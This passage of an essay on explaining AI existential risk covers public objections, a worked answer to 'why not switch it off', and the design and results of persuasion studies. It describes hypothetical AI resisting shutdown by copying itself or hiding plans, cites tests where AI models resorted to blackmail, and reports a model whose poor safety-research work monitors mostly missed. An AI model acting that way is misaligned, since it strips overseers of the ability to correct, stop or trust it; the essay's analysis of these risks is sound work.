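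Inviting questions takes less work. Yudkowsky and Soares put a "Submit a Question" link at the bottom of every page of the supplement, so a dissatisfied reader can ask a new question. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* asked readers what was missing and what was hard to understand, and let them comment on the working document behind each answer. The Stampy project also ran monthly threads, such as *All AGI safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)*, where people could ask questions without searching for an answer first. But the threads appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users are more likely than most people to have already encountered the subject.

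Comments on an existing explainer are another source of questions. Under Alexander's FAQ, one reader asked for a seventh section on why very smart people in high places say AI risk is not a problem. Another pointed out that any weapon an AI could use to kill everyone is also available to humans, who have a long history of killing each other. A third doubted Alexander's example of an AI that cures cancer by launching nuclear missiles, because a system that represents the meanings of words should place "cure cancer" far from "nuke humanity". This objection comes naturally to someone who has used a language model, but Alexander could hardly have expected it in 2016.

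### Insiders' battles

Several of these texts reply to objections that no newcomer has raised, a practice Linch criticizes. Alexander, for example, discusses "causal validity semantics", a proposal for an AI goal system that a layperson has no reason to know about.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracted a similar dispute. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, describes the intended readers as people who haven't read millions of words of "internecine AI safety debates", but thinks the book only partly explains some of its premises. Collier also argues that modern AI learns from human writing, and so from human values, which might make it safer than Yudkowsky once expected. In a forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee replied that the supplement had exhaustively answered this before Collier raised it. The discussion then turned to whether it matters that Yudkowsky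 once doubted the type of AI that has since succeeded.

Collier's point deserves an answer in any explainer, because an ordinary chatbot user could easily think of it. The history of Yudkowsky's opinions belongs only on a page for people who already follow the argument. Readers who don't know about a supplement won't see an answer that appears only there.

Writers can make the opposite mistake and assume too much. A reader with no background in AI stopped at the first sentence of AISafety.info's introduction, which says that AI systems have grown "increasingly capable". The reader asked what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of, and thought the sentence about human extinction, two sentences later, would probably lose a newcomer altogether. The team replied in *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* that it had to choose between leaving gaps in the reasoning, writing too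 much and covering too little, and that it had room for more text here. Cutting the insiders' questions would free some space for this extra explanation.

### Three objections from the press

Newspapers and magazines are a good place to find objections that have already reached the public. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns three of these objections into numbered premises and judges each argument. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from neutral outsiders. But it sets out the objections carefully enough for a critic to use.

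**Doesn't this distract from the harm AI is doing now?** The argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, allowing companies to frame it around the future, and leading politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find this largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They concede that some distraction is possible, because work on current harms, such as cleaning biased data, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

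Their evidence shows that concern about present harms didn't collapse, but it can't show how much there would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. Bengio answers the same objection by asking whether we should ignore future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. The comparison is memorable, but it establishes only that both problems deserve attention, and the critic's complaint is that one of them gets too much. A short answer should include the bills as well as the comparison.

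**Isn't the real problem human stupidity and malice?** On this view, AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, greed or poor regulation. We have good reasons to work on those anyway, so we needn't devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would reduce many risks, but they reject the conclusion because we could do both, and we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter.

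They also doubt that every catastrophe needs a human failing. Researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. A defender of the argument could call their lack of coordination a failing too, but then every harm from technology would count as the result of a human failing, and "fix human failings" would no longer be practical advice. This is a good reply to the argument's strong conclusion. But many people who raise the objection mean only that they worry more about terrorists using AI than about AI pursuing its own plans, and a writer can simply agree that terrorists using AI are a serious danger.

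**Won't we have plenty of chances to stop it?** Humanity could decide not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or shut it down. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think we would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence once it exists, because it could hack into systems, manipulate people and store copies of itself. Acting beforehand is more likely to work, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

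Their reply about the later chances depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. An AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually everything also exceeds them at avoiding capture. The reply won't satisfy a reader who is picturing an AI cleverer than today's but still fallible, so an explainer should specify which kind it is about.

### Naming the objection

A writer who uses an objection as a heading introduces it to readers who had never thought of it. In separate meta-analyses, the communication researchers Mike Allen and Daniel O'Keefe both found that, compared with messages that leave an objection out, messages that name and answer it are on average more persuasive, and messages that name it without answering it are less persuasive. These are averages, so a particular text may have a different effect, and the experiments were not about AI.

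AI Impacts prints selected counterarguments under its arguments without answering them, such as the point that elephants don't dominate beetles. If the averages carry over, the list is less persuasive than it would be without the counterarguments. That is reasonable for a list meant to help readers judge for themselves, but campaigners who copy the layout should add replies. Including the counterarguments also matters for polling, because a round that prints them tests a different text from one that doesn't.

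An explainer can unintentionally present objections without replies, because many people read only the headings. Somebody who skims Bengio's first FAQ this way will see 22 statements of why we needn't worry. The opening words of each answer should therefore respond directly to the objection. Alexander does this well, beginning answers with "No", "Maybe" or "Yes, but it might not work". If the critic is partly right, the answer can begin by saying so.

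### "Why not just switch it off?"

Most published answers to the question of why we couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI appeal to instrumental convergence. They say the AI would resist because staying on helps with almost any goal. Anthony Aguirre's *Couldn't we just turn AGI off* mentions that it could copy itself and lie. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* adds that the AI might persuade its overseers not to switch it off, and cites OpenAI's rating of its o1 model as a "medium" risk for persuasion. That example already needs replacing. A review in The Spectator makes the fair objection that we could still unplug a machine that has to trick or bribe us.

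The other kind of reason is that people might not press the switch in time. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes officials who left a rocket outdoors because moving it would have delayed the launch. They kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable until a hurricane was on its way and it was too late to move the rocket. Even an OpenAI engineer determined to stop GPT-4 would have had to shut down several services in several data centres. Bengio gives both kinds of reason, and notes that people who depend on an AI may fight to keep it running.

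Here is an answer in 25 words:

> We can switch off today's AI systems, but a much more capable AI could copy itself elsewhere or hide its plans, and people who depend on it might well object.

The first sentence concedes slightly too much to the sceptic about current systems, because a company can take its own chatbot offline but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. The words "could" and "might" also leave open the possibility that the switch will work on future systems. The answer doesn't explain why an AI would copy itself or hide anything. Readers may ask why, and those who don't may be reminded of a science-fiction film.

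With 120 words, there is room for the reason:

> We can with today's chatbots. The problem arises with a far more capable system that pursues a goal and can make plans. Even if it doesn't fear death, it has a good reason to stay switched on, because it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off. It could secretly copy itself to other computers, or behave well until stopping it is hard. Researchers are trying to build such systems so that they let people switch them off, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. People may also be reluctant to stop the system, because by the time anyone is sure something is wrong, hospitals and banks may already depend on it, and its owner could lose money by switching it off.

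This version contains more concessions. It covers only systems that pursue goals and make plans, so a sceptic can reply that companies should build something else. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* goes further, saying in a footnote that a calculator accepts correction perfectly and that some modern language models arguably do too. Another concession in the longer version is that researchers may solve the problem. Because part of the difficulty is human, it could be reduced by ordinary preparation, such as backup systems for hospitals and a rule about who decides to shut an AI down.

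Neither version claims that the AI would do anything terrible while it stayed on. A reader could accept either one and still imagine an AI that resists shutdown but only goes on sorting invoices. The answer should end with a link to the question of why the AI's goals might conflict with ours.

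## Testing a draft, and what the tests have found

The 120-word answer about switching off an AI includes a reason that the 25-word answer leaves out, but nobody can tell by rereading them which one readers will find more convincing. The same is true of the 60-word and 20-word versions of Linch's case. Most writers show a draft to friends, but friends are polite, and people who worry about AI tend to have friends who worry about it too. Strangers are better judges if the writer asks them the right questions and has something to compare their answers with.

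### A test worth running

Suppose the writer wants to know whether the 60-word case changes anybody's mind. A sound test has six steps:

1. Before anyone reads anything, ask everyone how likely the conclusion is. "How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?" works better than a question about things ending badly.
2. Let a computer choose at random who reads the case and who reads a comparison argument, which has the same length and tone but no bearing on the conclusion.
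3. Repeat the first question word for word.
4. Ask how far readers agree with each premise, including the unstated ones.
5. Ask a question about the text that a careless reader would get wrong.
6. A few weeks later, ask the first question again without showing the text.

Readers have to be assigned a text at random. If they chose for themselves, worried people would pick the warning and cheerful people would pick the other text, so the two groups would already differ before reading.

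The test includes a comparison argument because people often change their answers for reasons unrelated to what they read. They forget what they said, reconsider, or guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Suppose the average estimate rises from 20 to 24 percent among readers of the case, and from 20 to 22 percent among readers of an argument about AI and music. Two of the four percentage points would probably have appeared anyway, so the writer can credit the case with only the other two.

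One comparison text can't rule out every other explanation for a result. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, used two comparison groups. People in the main group spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI, in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist because of funding cuts. A second group wrote with the AI about something unrelated to policy, to measure the effect of the writing alone. A third group read about a girl who recovered from cancer thanks to a new therapy. That story plainly favours science, so it helps measure how much answers shift when participants can tell what the researchers want. Someone testing a case for AI risk could similarly give a third group a text that sounds alarmed about AI but offers no argument.

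The comprehension question needs to ask about the text's content, because people who misread something usually think they understood it and would answer yes to "Did you understand the text?" For the 60-word case, a better question would be "According to the text, how do AI systems come to have goals?" The right answer is that developers train the systems and hope for the best. Wrong options could be that developers program the goals in, or that users choose them.

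Discarding everyone who gets this wrong may leave groups that are no longer comparable, because a hard text loses more readers than an easy one. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, required at least seven correct answers out of nine. They kept 191 of the 200 people who read one of their texts, but only 162 of the 200 who read another. Careless readers will also see the published text, so the writer should look at everyone's answers first and the careful readers' answers second.

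Writers can find out what to rewrite by asking readers whether they agree with each premise. If most readers accept that nobody can set an AI's goals, but few accept that the AI would get its way, another paragraph on training is wasted effort. These questions should come after readers repeat their estimate, because judging premises one at a time can change what people think of the conclusion.

The last step, asking readers again a month later, shows whether the change lasts. Right after reading, people remember the text and know that someone is watching for its effect. After a month, most will have forgotten the wording, and their answers are closer to what the writer wants to know. Researchers who test texts about AI risk have mostly skipped this step.

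### How many readers

A test with too few readers can easily miss a real effect, and the effects it does find may be flukes. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, start from the standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the writer wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the writer accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when the text has no effect. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84, which means the test will detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. With these values, 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7.

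People disagree widely about the probability of extinction. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, each group needs 15.7 × 900 ÷ 9, or about 1,570 people, to detect a 3-point shift. Detecting a 1.3-point shift requires about 8,360 per group. An effect half as large needs four times as many readers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Asking people for an estimate before they read the draft, as well as after, means the test needs far fewer people. Most of the spread in the final answers comes from disagreements people had before reading, and the writer can adjust for these. The saving depends on r, the correlation between the first and second answers. Borm and colleagues show that adjusting the second answer for the first multiplies the required sample by 1 − r². If r is 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so the test needs 64 percent fewer people.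 Subtracting the first answer from the second is easier and gives a factor of 2 − 2r, which is nearly as good at 0.4 when r is 0.8. But when r is below 0.5, subtracting requires more people than ignoring the first answer.

| Difference to detect | People per group, using the second answer only | Using the change between answers | Adjusting the second answer for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 141 | 57 | 51 |
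| 3 points | 1,570 | 628 | 565 |
| 1.3 points | 8,360 | 3,340 | 3,010 |

Argyle, Busby and colleagues paid participants $3 each in a 2024 online political experiment, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). At that rate, two groups of 565 would cost about $3,400, plus the survey company's fees.

One drawback of asking the same question twice is that people may remember their first answer and stick to it to appear consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no sign of this in six experiments, and many researchers adopted the method as a result. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) found, with 13,163 American adults, that asking twice does shrink the measured effect. It reports three experiments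 of the kind described here, each run on three samples. The effect was smaller in all nine cases, by 10 to 56 percent, with a median of about 25 percent.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, even in very short surveys, and the arithmetic supports this. If a 3-point effect shrank by a quarter, to 2.25 points, the adjusted test would need about 1,000 people per group, which is more than 565 but well below 1,570.

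The follow-up is the expensive part. If half of a 3-point shift lasts a month and the correlation with people's first answers has fallen to 0.6, each group needs about 4,000 people who come back to detect what remains. Researchers can recruit samples of this size. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people talked with AI models that tried to persuade them on political issues. A blogger with one draft can't do that, but could still look for big problems. About 50 readers per group are enough to detect a 10-point difference, and ten are enough to find a sentence that nobody understands.

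### Liking a text and being moved by it

In an early pilot study, Gates and Burns (2022) showed introductions to AI safety to 28 machine-learning researchers, picked at random from those who had published at three leading conferences. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They rated a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher, highest and a piece by Carlsmith lowest. In general, they preferred technical material by people in their own field.

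With so few people, the order could easily have been different. The larger problem is that Gates and Burns measured the researchers' approval of the texts and didn't ask whether their estimate of the risk had changed. Steinhardt's posts contain little about catastrophe, so readers had less to disagree with, and a text on an unrelated subject might have scored even higher.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts, 2024) reports polls of about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the estimate again. Ten of the texts were the arguments on AI Impacts' list. The eleventh, included for comparison, was also introduced as an argument that AI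 might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

In the main round, 20 percent of participants raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent gave the same answer twice. The ten real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 points.

Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven. Only two arguments, both real, did worse at raising estimates. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. The wording of the question is a more likely explanation. The text makes a good case that AI will change music, and people who called it compelling may have meant only that. The poll should have asked how strongly the text supports the claim that AI threatens humanity.

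Even so, a writer can learn little about readers' beliefs from a high rating. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3, and one participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 while lowering their own estimate from 26 percent to zero.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human activity getting out of control. One of them, which AI Impacts calls human non-alignment, is that people who agree on what is good today might choose very different futures if they had much more power, and other people would consider some of those futures catastrophic. The catastrophic tools argument and one about the speed of change also did well. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as the second species argument, came next.

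The argument from expert opinion raised belief least, which surprised AI Impacts because campaigners cite experts so often. A commenter under the post suggested this was because the text gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24 percent and a median of 11. Many people who trusted the experts therefore had a reason to lower their estimate. An appeal to experts that contains no number, such as the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, might do better, but this poll doesn't show whether it would.

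### What 500 answers can show

AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. Rough calculations show which results are worth attention.

The ranking of the arguments deserves very little confidence. If the main round divided its participants evenly, about 45 people read each text. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.8 between answers before and after reading, comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more, which is over eight times the average rise. Even if all eleven texts had the same effect, chance would typically put the best and worst eight or nine points apart. The changes in people's answers may have varied less than this assumes, since 65 percent of people repeated their answer, but half as much variation would still leave a gap of about four points. This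 evidence is too weak to justify dropping the expert argument from a leaflet, or building one around human misuse.

The evidence for an overall rise is only slightly stronger. In a round of 500, the percentages work out to roughly 100 people going up and 75 going down. If each of those 175 people had chosen a direction by tossing a coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time. The arguments may well have had a small effect, but the poll doesn't establish it.

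Some participants whose estimates changed may not have changed their minds. Participants gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range, and those using sliders changed their estimates more often, both up and down. AI Impacts suggests that people couldn't remember exactly where they had put the slider. Participants using buttons also gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because a button for "less than 1 percent" made such a low answer seem acceptable. A writer comparing two drafts should therefore use the same format for both, and shouldn't compare the results with a poll that used a different one.

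The effect of counterarguments is harder to attribute to chance, although it comes from only 40 people. When AI Impacts printed objections under the arguments without answering them, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If people had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. The result also agrees with Allen and O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections make a message less persuasive.

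But AI Impacts showed the two versions in different rounds and did not assign people to them at random, so the rounds may have differed in other ways too. A new test could randomly assign people to read an argument with no objections, with objections but no replies, or with both. If replies brought estimates back up, writers could include the strongest objections without weakening their case. If they didn't, writers would have to choose between being persuasive and being fair to the other side.

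### An evening at Harvard

Much larger shifts appeared at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, where Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares survey answers from before and after the event for the 89 people whose surveys could be matched.

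The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, or from 50 to 70 percent if each range counts as its midpoint. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median exaggerates the change because it can only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

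Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Those who knew a great deal raised theirs by 3 points on average. Among the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it, but these numbers are too small to mean much. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, which may be too much to gain in an hour on a question that specialists disagree about.

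Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was already at 93 percent and rose to 96 percent. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73 to 85 percent.

The attendees chose to come to a talk about why everyone would die, and they were already unusual before it began. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5 percent, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and that attendees may have felt pressure to report more worry after a talk arguing for it. Soares also had a stake in the result, because he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

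The event also had no comparison group that spent the hour on another subject and then answered the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the 6-point rise came from the argument. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or put their phones away, the real shift was smaller. And the survey didn't ask how much people already knew until the end, when an hour of discussion might have changed what they counted as "a great deal".

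The figures are reasonable evidence that an interested audience can leave such an event more worried than when it arrived. But the event lasted an hour and let people put their doubts to the speaker, so the figures are poor evidence of how a 60-word text affects a stranger who reads it online.

### Articles and headlines

Hou and colleagues had people read longer texts about AI, with no speaker. Most of their 815 participants read neutral explainers about language models or recommendation systems, some of which described AI in human terms (anthropomorphic language). A separate "Doomsday" group of 97 read excerpts from three published articles on AI's dangers: a survey of catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on Hinton leaving Google, and an account of tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

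The Doomsday readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and about 37 for safety testing.

The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question that matters most to the case for AI risk. This is odd, because the articles were largely about that. Hou and colleagues may have missed a change because of how they asked. They used different statements before and after the reading, so that people wouldn't simply repeat their answers, and the same set always came first. If the second set was harder to agree with, that would have hidden some of the change in people's views. People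 may also become gloomier about AI in general without accepting that it will escape human control. Asking about each premise separately would help to tell these explanations apart.

For the Doomsday group, Hou and colleagues report only the change from before to after. Subtracting the change among the 718 people who read neutral texts, a natural comparison group, would have made the result more convincing. The very large Bayes factor for social impact makes it unlikely that chance produced the shift, but it doesn't rule out other reasons people change their answers.

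The experiment's main result was that, for 12 of 13 outcomes, the evidence favoured little or no difference between readers of the human-sounding and neutral versions. The remaining outcome was inconclusive. Linch's talk of "minds" that "want" things may therefore affect readers' views less than critics of such language fear. But the experiment covered only a single sitting and explainers about existing technology. Those words could matter more in an argument for AI risk, where the dispute is often about whether a machine can want anything.

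Most people see far less than three articles. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested exposure closer to a glance at a news site. In three experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to see either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. Each set of headlines covered one subject, either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in subject but not in style.

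The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, and both increases remained significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested. On a ten-point scale, the third experiment found a rise of 0.31, which was not significant after the correction. The effects are modest, but the samples were good and people read only a few sentences of text. The ratings don't measure how far anyone's P(doom) moved, because the question asked whether AI would cause "or be capable of causing" the problem, and a reader could rate the capability highly while still thinking the event very unlikely.

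Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, one of the objections that Swoboda and colleagues found in the press. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had seen the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

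This is stronger evidence than Bengio's comparison with sea-level rise, which answers the same objection, because it measures what readers do. But it answers only part of the objection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that the result counts against the idea that individuals get distracted but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Unlike a survey participant, a politician with time for only one AI bill has to prioritize.

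### One message or a conversation

A writer with a finished draft may wonder whether to produce separate versions for parents, engineers and churchgoers, or to replace the page with a chatbot that answers each reader's doubts. The best available comparison is about politics. Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how schools should handle controversial topics. The AI model GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

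- one generic message
- one message tailored to the participant's characteristics and opinions
- a conversation of six turns in which the AI argued its case
- a conversation of six turns in which the AI asked questions meant to help people persuade themselves

People who received the AI's arguments generally moved 2.5 to 4 percentage points further towards the other side than people in the two control groups. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the four methods would differ in effectiveness in the order listed, with the generic message the least effective. Instead, the generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the argumentative conversation. The questioning approach was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no clear effect on attitudes.

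The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between methods, so tailoring or conversation could still have a smaller advantage. Argyle and colleagues cite some experiments in which tailored AI messages had a significant advantage and others in which they had little. Each participant in their own experiments had only one short conversation, and a friend who returns to the subject over several months might be more persuasive.

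Petrova (2026), reporting on the study for a psychology news site in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes the winning approach as "a single basic argument". The argument was basic only in that it was the same for everyone. GPT-4 was instructed to act as an expert and write the strongest possible paragraph for the opposing view. The finding makes one good text for everybody a sensible place for writers to start, but it doesn't show that any simple text will do.

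Nobody knows how well the result carries over to AI risk. Most Americans have heard arguments about immigration for years, and many have settled opinions. They have heard much less about superintelligence, so a first argument might move them further, as it seemed to move the newcomers at Harvard. But they may also have more basic questions, which they can ask in a conversation but not when reading a paragraph. An experiment could test this by giving one group the 60-word case to read and having another discuss the same case with a chatbot for five minutes.

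Such a test should also vary the wording, as the study did. GPT-4 wrote a slightly different message for each participant, so the results don't depend on one unusually good or bad paragraph. A writer who wants to know whether four-step arguments work better than FAQs needs several examples of each, preferably by different people, because comparing one of each shows only which of those two texts did better with those readers.

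## Where readers stop following

In the main round of AI Impacts' poll, 65 percent of participants gave the same estimate before and after reading an argument. Some may have doubted a premise. Others may have accepted every premise until they saw the conclusion, or found no flaw and still distrusted the argument. These groups look identical in the results, but a writer would have to change something different for each. People who accept the conclusion may still not act on it.

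### Doubts about the premises

The most detailed evidence on which premises people reject comes from a survey of AI experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66 percent of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Because only about 10 percent of those contacted responded, people with strong opinions in either direction may be overrepresented.

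Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the six statements that matter most here:

| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers, average | Academics, average | Industry, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
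| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

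Each average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from only seven people, but the pattern is still useful. Academics and safety researchers nearly agree that drives for self-preservation will emerge, and they are only half a point apart on whether AI will be a mere tool. They are much further apart on the off switch, so a writer addressing academics might spend fewer words on why an AI would want to stay on and more on why people couldn't, or wouldn't, turn it off.

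"Too far away" was the most popular of the three objections to the premises, and it can mean at least two things. Some people think the technology won't exist for a long time. Others distrust the method of prediction, and another chart won't persuade them. One participant complained about a passage that extended a trend line into the future, writing that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length known to physics.

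The last two statements that mention risk are compatible. If 43 percent think the risks are overstated and 77 percent think researchers should be concerned, at least 20 percent must agree with both. A reader who calls the case exaggerated may already support much of what the writer wants.

### Whether the problem is ignorance

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, as had 70 percent of academics. In the abstract, 21 percent is the share who had heard of the term, but in the text it is the share who knew it well or fairly well. For the alignment problem, 33 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

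People who knew the terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

The data only weakly support the idea that learning about instrumental convergence makes people take AI risk more seriously. The correlation between knowing the concept and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI read more about it, and safety researchers do so for a living. People can also accept the idea without knowing the term. In the survey, 63 percent didn't really know what instrumental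 convergence was, but 51 percent expected self-preservation drives, so at least 14 percent accepted the claim without knowing its name. A short case can explain that a machine can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, without teaching the vocabulary. A brief reading in the same survey had no clear effect on respondents' views.

### What researchers objected to in 2022

Interviews can show what people mean by answers like these. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers and recorded their reactions to each part of the argument.

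- **Advanced AI will arrive.** 75 percent thought so, but more of them expected it in 50 to 200 years than in the next 50. Another 22 percent said it would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it.
- **It will fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous.** Opinion was split. Doubters said that normal development would solve such problems, that companies would test systems before using them, that alignment didn't have to be perfect, or that humans aren't aligned with each other either.
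- **It will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.** Opinion was split here too. Doubters said that designers wouldn't give an AI an objective with that result, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it.

Seventeen people added that they were more worried about misuse.

In a follow-up five or six months later, 51 percent of respondents said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is impressive for one conversation, but there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could include becoming more confident that the argument is wrong. An interviewer can also respond to each person's particular doubts. Of 30 people who said at some point that advanced AI would never arrive, nine went on to estimate when it might.

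Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, describes similar reactions from students, postdocs and a few professors. Many strongly felt that AI is just a tool and will do what we want. They found deliberate harm, such as a government using AI for surveillance, much more plausible than unintended harm. They took Hobbhahn less seriously if the conversation began with extinction, and became more interested if it began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to find out what a model has learned. These are one person's impressions, mostly from one German university, but they fit the interviews well.

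### Which objections have aged badly

The progress of 2026 has most weakened the "too far away" objection. Researchers who couldn't see how AI would get from image recognition to original science have since watched it solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. AI doesn't yet meet Field's definition of AGI in every area, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. It is reasonable to expect the remaining gap to take ten years to close, but harder to argue that ten years is too far away to worry about.

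The objection "They'll test it first" is also weaker than it was. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, but its monitors mostly missed the model's poor work on safety research. Testing did eventually reveal the problem, so the objection still has some force, but a writer can now answer it with an example instead of a thought experiment.

The same episode is evidence against the idea that AI will simply do what we want, and weaker evidence that AI has goals of its own. Today's agents can work unsupervised for hours, so calling them "only tools" sounds odd, but a sceptic can still say they are very good tools.

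The objection about the off switch has barely changed, because the argument concerns systems that don't exist yet. The public still agrees with the academics about misuse. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on a September 2026 poll in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

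### Taking a premise back

Some readers accept each premise in turn, decide that the conclusion can't be right, and go back to reject a premise they had accepted. This can be logical, though writers find it exasperating.

Philosophers associate the move with G. E. Moore (1873–1958), who used it against sceptics about the external world. A sceptic might argue:

- If I can't rule out that a demon is deceiving me, I don't know that I have hands.
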